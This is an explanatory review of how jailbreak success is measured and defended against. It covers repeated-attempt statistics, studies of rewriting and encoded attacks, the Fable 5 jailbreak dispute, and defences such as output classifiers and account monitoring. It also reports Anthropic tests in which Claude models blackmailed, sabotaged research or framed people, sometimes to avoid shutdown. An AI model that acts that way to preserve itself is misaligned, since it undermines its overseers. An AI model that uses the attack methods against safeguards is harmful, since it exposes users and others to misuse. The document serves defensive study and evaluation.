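Suppose a model answers a forbidden request with probability p each time somebody sends it, so it refuses with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance of two refusals in a row is (1 − p)², and the chance of K refusals in a row is (1 − p)^K. The only alternative to K refusals is at least one answer, which gives:

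chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues take the example of a prompt that has a 1% chance of success on each attempt (p = 1%). The chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and passes 95% at the 299th. The model is no weaker by then, but someone who tries the prompt once will almost certainly see a refusal, while someone who sends it 300 times with a script will almost certainly get an answer.

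Real attempts are often not independent. At temperature zero, repeating a prompt mostly produces the same response, so extra attempts add little. Within one conversation, the model's earlier refusals are part of the input for its next reply, which may make another refusal more or less likely. An attacker who rewords the prompt after every refusal also changes p.

Even when attempts are independent, the formula gives too high a figure for repeated attempts if it uses the average for requests with different success rates. Suppose a model never answers one request and answers another 2% of the time. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that 60% of requests will succeed at least once in 90 attempts. The correct figure is 42%, because the chance is still zero for the first request and has reached 84% for the second.

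Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replaced the single p with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how p varies between requests. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. For a large number of attempts N, they derived this approximation:

share of requests with at least one success ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

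C is a constant that depends on α and β. When α is small, many requests almost never get an answer, so the share answered at least once rises slowly with more attempts. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4, which makes C about 1.69 and the average success rate 9.1%. If every request had a 9.1% chance, 100 attempts at each would succeed at least once on 99.99% of them. Under the beta distribution, 100 attempts succeed on roughly 73% and 1,000 on 89%.

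Feng and colleagues also tried the method on real attacks. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points. Which of two attacks worked better could also depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

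### What a run of refusals rules out

A tester who has seen only refusals can turn the formula around and ask how high p could still be. If the model refused n times in a row, the chance of that result was (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

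For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Refusals in a row | The success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One refusal is compatible with a model that answers 19 times out of 20. Even after 300 refusals in 300 attempts, the model could still answer about 1% of the time, and at that rate another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one answer.

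The bound applies only to what the tester sampled. If a model refuses the same request 300 times when the user threatens to delete the model, the result doesn't limit how often it would comply with another request or under another threat. If the tester instead sends 300 randomly chosen requests once each, the bound applies to the average compliance rate across the collection they came from. The model might still comply every time with one in every hundred requests in that collection.

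Larsen's figures look more reassuring. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the verdict from many responses 92.5% of the time, ranging from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at 1.0. To get above 97% agreement, he needed one response at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and ten with all temperatures combined. These sample sizes suit a tester who wants to know what a model usually does. But if the verdict is the most common label, as in Larsen's stability measure, a request that the model answers once in 20 attempts still counts as refused, and finding such rare answers takes far more attempts.

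One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. But people who post a successful jailbreak seldom say how many times they tried, and if the success could have come at any point in 100 attempts, the rate might be as low as 0.05%. The evaluator may also have wrongly judged the response harmful. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a success required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one, and traced the drop to chance variation in the evaluator.

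### How many attempts does a comparison need?

To find out whether a threat or a frightening story makes a difference, a tester has to compare two success rates, which takes much more data than showing that a model can fail. Kuznetsov and colleagues' rates of 1.58% after neutral text and 2.61% after a stressful story make a useful example. A standard formula, of the kind built into *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, gives the number of independent attempts needed in each condition:

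n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.0158 and p₂ = 0.0261, the formula gives about 3,000 attempts per condition. Rounding the rates to 1.6% and 2.6% first gives about 3,200, because the result depends on the square of the gap between them. Detecting a rise from 35.3% to 51.3%, the size of the persuasion effect in Meincke and colleagues' 2026 experiment, would take only about 150 attempts per condition.

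Sending 30 requests 100 times each gives less evidence about a model than 3,000 independent attempts would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that scores vary both because some questions are harder than others and because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Repeating questions reduces only the second kind of variation. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. With one answer per question, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 percentage points, and with ten it is 7.5. Unlimited repeats would only lower it to about 6.6.

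Treating related questions as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent. Reducing it to the smaller figure would take nine times as much data.

Suppose a tester sends 500 requests, each 50 times with a threat and 50 times without, for 25,000 responses per condition, and gets success rates like those of Kuznetsov and colleagues. If the threat's effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the test can reliably detect an average rise of about 0.7 points. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the smallest reliably detectable rise is about 1.3 points, so the test could easily miss a rise of one point. Detecting smaller rises would then require more requests, since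 repeating the same ones more often would hardly help.

Using the same requests in both conditions helps. In another of Miller's examples, this pairing cuts the variance by a third without adding any requests.

### Fifty requests, a hundred times each

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and 50 forbidden requests with no threat, story or other jailbreak added. In their main test, with one response per request, the model had answered none of the 50 according to any of their evaluators. They then sent each unchanged request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. A request counted as a success if at least one response passed:

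| Evaluator | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Scored criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | – | About 42% |

The results in the two columns are compatible. Suppose each of the 50 requests had a 0.69% chance of success per attempt. If each were tried 100 times, about half would succeed at least once, but a test that tried each only once would have a 71% chance of finding no successes.

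The top row of the table mostly reflects the evaluator. A request counts as a success if even one of its 100 responses lacks a refusal phrase, so false positives accumulate just as real successes do. An evaluator that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses would, after 100 responses each, count 63% of the requests the model never answered as successes. Nguyen and colleagues did find incoherent text among the responses, some of it containing words from the request.

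The manual review is better evidence that some successes were real, and it agreed fairly closely with the scored criteria. But it was informal, with one author judging the responses without a written standard. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training had made harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. Chouldechova and colleagues had also got answers by repeating plain requests, but at a much higher temperature than the ordinary setting used here. Neither result applies to the leading models of 2026.

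### One wording out of many

A model that refuses a request 300 times when it comes with one threat may still answer it when it comes with another. No published study has measured this for threats, but Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured it for two other attacks in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. In one, a second model rewrites the request in a chosen style, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. In the other, the attacker sends the request in an invented code. Maple and colleagues tried 9 combinations of settings for the rewriting attack and 36 for the code attack, on the same 100 requests.

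They then compared the best single combination with the share of requests on which any combination had worked:

| Attack and model | Best combination | All combinations together | Missed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral 7B | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| Rewriting, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 93% | 18 points |
| Code, Mistral 7B | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| Code, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 85% | 33 points |
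| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

A tester who picked a combination at random could have been wrong by much more. On Mistral, 30 of the 36 versions of the code attack worked on at most 28% of requests, and the average was 16%.

Some of the gap may come from more attempts rather than more varied wording. Each combination got one try at each request, so the combined figure for the code attack reflects 36 attempts per request, while the figure for the best combination reflects one. Maple and colleagues did not report how often the best combination succeeds over 36 tries, a control that would separate the effect of new wording from that of repeated attempts.

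Attackers can also learn from each reply. In the rewriting attack, the second model revised its prompt after seeing the target's response. Averaged over the three styles, success on Mistral rose from 20% with one round to 59% with three, and on Qwen from 31% to 67%. Three independent attempts at the first-round rates would have given about 49% and 67%. So revision seems to have helped more than repetition alone would have on Mistral, but there is no clear sign of this on Qwen. These are small models, and with only 100 requests the ten-point difference on Mistral is uncertain.

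A single-message test shows even less about how a model behaves in a conversation, where its own earlier answers become part of the prompt. In their preliminary study, Meincke and colleagues saw compliance jump when an easier request came first, which a tester who sent only single messages would have missed. Nor does a test with one pasted threat cover a person who pleads with a chatbot for an hour and can change the wording, respond to its answers and start again in a new window.

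### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led the US government to impose controls that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release. No published account says the jailbreak used a threat or an emotional appeal, but the case is relevant because the people involved disagreed about how much one success showed.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

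Almost everything known about Amazon's role comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that Amazon called officials on 11 June about a report in which its researchers got past the safeguards and reached capabilities that threatened national security. At least five other companies called too. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run its tests.

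On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both down for everyone. The next day David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to him, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

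The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned the suspicion in their talks.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the technique narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

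The formula for a run of refusals doesn't apply to those thousands of hours, because a skilled search is not a series of independent attempts at the same thing. Testers also had some success. AISI had built a partial jailbreak within a few hours, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The security expert Katie Moussouris read the research paper after Anthropic sent it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that Fable had refused to review some code for security problems but had agreed to an ordinary request to repair it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. She considered this everyday defensive work, not a bypass. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read the paper, so her account is valuable but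 hard to check.

When the dispute ended, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It describes the technique as a way of bypassing the safeguards and adds that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the earlier statement had not mentioned. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It also said that Fable's safeguards deliberately block some tasks that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and that the technique had only got the model to do tasks within that margin.

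If that is right, both sides were partly correct. The researchers had got the model to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but an attacker would have gained nothing that weaker models didn't already offer. The comparison with weaker models works like a control prompt because it measures what the bypass added. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

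The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. According to DW, one condition was that Anthropic commit to proactively looking for security risks and addressing them. At a House hearing in July, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

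Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 90 times would have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said whatever got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A success rate is mainly relevant to the effort. A threat that worked every time would still score low on the first criterion if it only produced information that any search engine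 could find.

### What an adequate test would need

No published test of threats or emotional appeals meets all of the following conditions, though each has a precedent in research on jailbreaks or model evaluation.

1. Matched controls. The tester sends every forbidden request in four forms: alone, with neutral text of similar length, with a danger that is merely described, and with the same danger made to depend on the model's answer. The bare request gets as many attempts as the others. For emotional appeals, the last two forms become a sad or frightening background and a plea based on it.

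2. Many wordings. Several people write at least 20 versions of each kind of text, varying who is in danger and how badly. The results should include the average version, the best one and the share of requests on which any version worked. The neutral texts need just as many versions, or the threats will look better simply because they had more chances.

3. Repeats. The tester uses the temperature that ordinary users get and reports how success grows with the number of attempts. For claims that a model almost never gives in, a smaller set of requests needs at least 300 attempts each.

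4. Conversations. Some trials run over many messages, with a control conversation of the same length that contains no pressure. Others use attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Half of these attackers may use threats and emotion and the other half may not, with the same limit on messages for both.

5. A validated evaluator. People check the evaluator's successes and a large sample of its failures for each model and each form of the request, without knowing which form was used.

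6. Stated uncertainty. The tester calculates margins of error from the variation between requests and wordings, not from the total number of responses, and adjusts for every comparison made, including those that showed nothing. A finding of no effect should come with the smallest effect that the test could have detected.

A basic version would take 40,000 responses per model (500 requests in four forms, with 20 wordings or repeats of each), slightly fewer than the 42,000 per model that Meincke and colleagues collected in 2026. The conversations, long runs of repeats and human labelling would add to the work. With 500 requests, the study might still miss a one-point rise if threats affect some requests much more than others.

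## Which defences work against threats and emotional appeals?

Checking the model's answer is the most promising defence, because a threat or a plea changes how a user asks but not what a harmful answer contains. Developers have tested such checks against jailbreaks in general, but apparently never against threats or emotional appeals alone. They can also change the model's training, rewrite the user's message before the model answers, or monitor an account's behaviour over many attempts.

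### Rewriting the message

If a fearful tone makes a model more likely to comply, a developer can remove the tone before the model receives the message. Panda and Rai tried this on the 16 models they had attacked with fearful, pleading and other styles. They had GPT-4.1 turn each styled request into a neutral one with the same meaning, then sent the result to the model under test. The table gives the share of requests answered, averaged over the models:

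| Collection | Original wording | Rewritten in a style | Rewritten again to be neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

On MultiJail and HarmBench, neutral rewriting brought the average rate of answered requests almost back to its original level, but it helped some models less. Llama 3.2 3B still answered 21.0% of the HarmBench requests after rewriting, three times its original rate. Some of the average drop may also come from the counting, since each request appears to have had 11 chances to get an answer in the styled figures. If each request had only one neutral version, the rate would have fallen even if rewriting did nothing.

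On JailbreakHub, neutral rewriting took the rate far below that of the original wording, which had no added style to remove, so GPT-4.1 must have removed something else. JailbreakHub comes from Shen and colleagues' work on jailbreak prompts, so some of the originals may have contained a role-play or another trick, and removing that would be a benefit. But GPT-4.1 may also have softened the requests themselves, in which case the models were answering different questions. Panda and Rai take the lower rates as causal evidence that style drives the jailbreaks. To support that, they would need to rewrite the original requests in the same way and see how much the rewriting changes when there is no style to remove.

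They tested only harmful requests, so the results don't show how rewriting affects other messages. Rewriting can remove information carried by the tone. A calm version of a message from somebody considering suicide could hide the distress that the model most needs to detect, and a user who asked for spelling corrections to a letter about a funeral could get it back with the grief removed. Threats are a different problem because a warning that somebody will die is still a threat in a neutral tone. The rewriter can only remove it by deleting a claim that may be true.

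Rewriting prompts in neutral language could also help some people in distress. Miao and colleagues found that models refused more harmless requests after a distressed statement than after a calm one, and neutral wording might avoid those refusals.

### Training under pressure

A developer can also train the model on example conversations in which users threaten it or write in distress, and it refuses forbidden requests and helps with permitted ones. Nobody can list every possible threat, so the value of this training depends on whether it carries over to situations it didn't include.

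Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied that problem at Anthropic. Their tests put the model in fictional situations where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, in some cases to avoid being shut down. These are not jailbreaks, because no user asks for anything forbidden, but some do involve a threat to the model. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved:

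| Added training material | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations resembled the tests least, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave an opinion. Training on them worked as well as training on the largest set, which had 28 times as much text, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Without the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

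Kutasov and colleagues came closer to training under emotional pressure by adding about 12,000 fictional stories to the training data. The characters in these stories set healthy boundaries and kept their composure in difficult conversations. Misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the composure mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have had the same effect.

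Some researchers consider it sensible to train a model directly against one specific jailbreak, but warn that this can stop the jailbreak without fixing the wider weakness behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in tests that resembled situations Anthropic had trained it on. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had newer training. A model trained to resist ten particular threats might likewise give in to a different one.

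OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested training models on documents about AI behaviour after their initial training on text but before later training. On realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents survived later training. The two studies used different models and documents, so it is hard to say why only one found a lasting benefit.

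In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some training material generalizes much better than other material. A developer who trains a model on threats should therefore also test it on kinds of threats that the training left out. None of these experiments measured refusals when a user made a threat.

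### Checking the answer

A separate classifier that reads only the model's answers can defend against threats and emotional appeals because they aren't part of its input. A customer may beg the bookshop chatbot for the ending of a novel, threaten to delete the chatbot or ask politely, but the forbidden answer names the murderer in each case. The classifier can look for that name and block the answer even if the model gives in.

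Anthropic has published the fullest figures for this kind of defence. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that check both the user's messages and the model's answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote rules about what was allowed, had Claude generate many examples of permitted and forbidden text from them, and trained the classifiers on the results. An early prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports on a later system:

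| Measure | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Result of attacks | 4.4% of test jailbreaks succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The 2025 and 2026 attack results aren't comparable. The 2025 figure comes from 10,000 prompts generated by a program, while the 2026 figure comes from people searching for weaknesses over 1,700 hours, and one weakness may work many times. The standard for a successful attack was also demanding. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026), the paper behind the newer system, reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This doesn't rule out an attack that got seven. Anthropic tested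 its own product in both cases.

A public trial of the 2025 system gives a little evidence about which attacks succeed. In a week, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, and four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic lists role-play and encoded text among the most successful strategies, but not threats or emotional appeals. It doesn't say how many people tried those.

A threat also leaves the answer in plain language, which should make the answer easier to catch. Some attacks on the classifiers instead disguised their content, and some of these cut the model's score on the GPQA Diamond science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. To counter such disguises, the 2026 system evaluates the request and the answer together, which more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in human testing. But a classifier that reads the request also reads any threat or plea in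 it, so its developer can no longer assume that tone doesn't affect its decisions and would need control prompts to find out.

The 2026 system saves computing power by first checking the model's activations and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This approach might work well against jailbreaks such as DAN, which left the harm signal intact in Chua and colleagues' experiment.

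Checking the model's answer works well for requests that are forbidden whatever the reason, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. It is much less useful when the right answer depends on the reason. The correct reply to a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets includes the toxic dose, which somebody planning a poisoning would also want.

### Watching across attempts

A better check on each answer lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds, but an attacker can compensate by trying more times. A provider that monitors the attacker's account can limit the number of attempts.

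Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can make 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider suspends an account after detecting five failed attempts, that chance falls to about 5% when it detects every failure and about 10% when it detects only half. So a detector that is too unreliable to block single messages may be good enough to stop repeated attempts, provided that attackers can't easily open new accounts.

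*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The system therefore also records attempts that Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

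Those rates measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. The model giving the assessment has also just read the threat or plea, which may still affect its assessment. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a 1% false-positive rate would make about 93% of the flags false, so a single flag justifies a closer look but not a suspension.

Monitoring is harder when businesses build products on Claude, because many people may use the model through one customer's account. Anthropic advises these businesses to consider giving each user an ID, and to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. Some customers also have agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their conversations, so it has no history to examine. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has begun testing for these customers,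 which looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

Another defence is to let the model end the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability, for use only as a last resort after persistent harmful or abusive requests (Jackson, 2025, *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*). This would stop prolonged bullying in one conversation, but it doesn't count attempts made in others.

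### The cost to people in distress

A filter that treated emotion as a sign of an attack would mostly stop innocent people. Suppose that a million messages include 1,000 forbidden requests, 200 of them with a threat or a plea, and that 2% of the other messages come from people who are frightened, grieving or angry. The filter would block the 200 attacks and almost 20,000 ordinary messages. Kuznetsov and colleagues measured a success rate of about 2.6% after stressful stories. At that rate, only about five of the 200 attacks would have worked without the filter. Giarrusso and colleagues had GPT-5 look for persuasion techniques, which carries the same risk of blocking ordinary messages.

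No developer appears to have published how often its safeguards wrongly refuse people in distress. Anthropic could measure this in its existing tests of Claude on subjects such as self-harm, which include ambiguous cases and long conversations. The 0.05% wrongful refusal rate for its 2026 classifiers is an average over all harmless requests. If 1% of those requests came from distressed people and every wrongful refusal fell on them, the classifiers would refuse them 5% of the time. This extreme case is unlikely for classifiers aimed at weapons, but it is consistent with the 0.05% average.

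The closest measurement is Miao and colleagues' comparison of distressed and calm statements, which used no filter. A developer could run the same comparison on a complete system, with its classifiers switched on, and count both outright refusals and answers that offer only sympathy.

Suspending an account harms the user more than refusing one message, because the user loses the whole service. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. We can't calculate an error rate from these figures, because they cover every kind of violation and many people who were wrongly banned may never have appealed.

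Repeated flags are also weaker evidence than they seem if the detector reacts to tone. Someone who is grieving may write in the same way every night for a month, and a detector that wrongly flags one of those messages will probably flag the others. A provider would be less likely to close an account by mistake if it counted only forbidden requests and had a person read some of them first.
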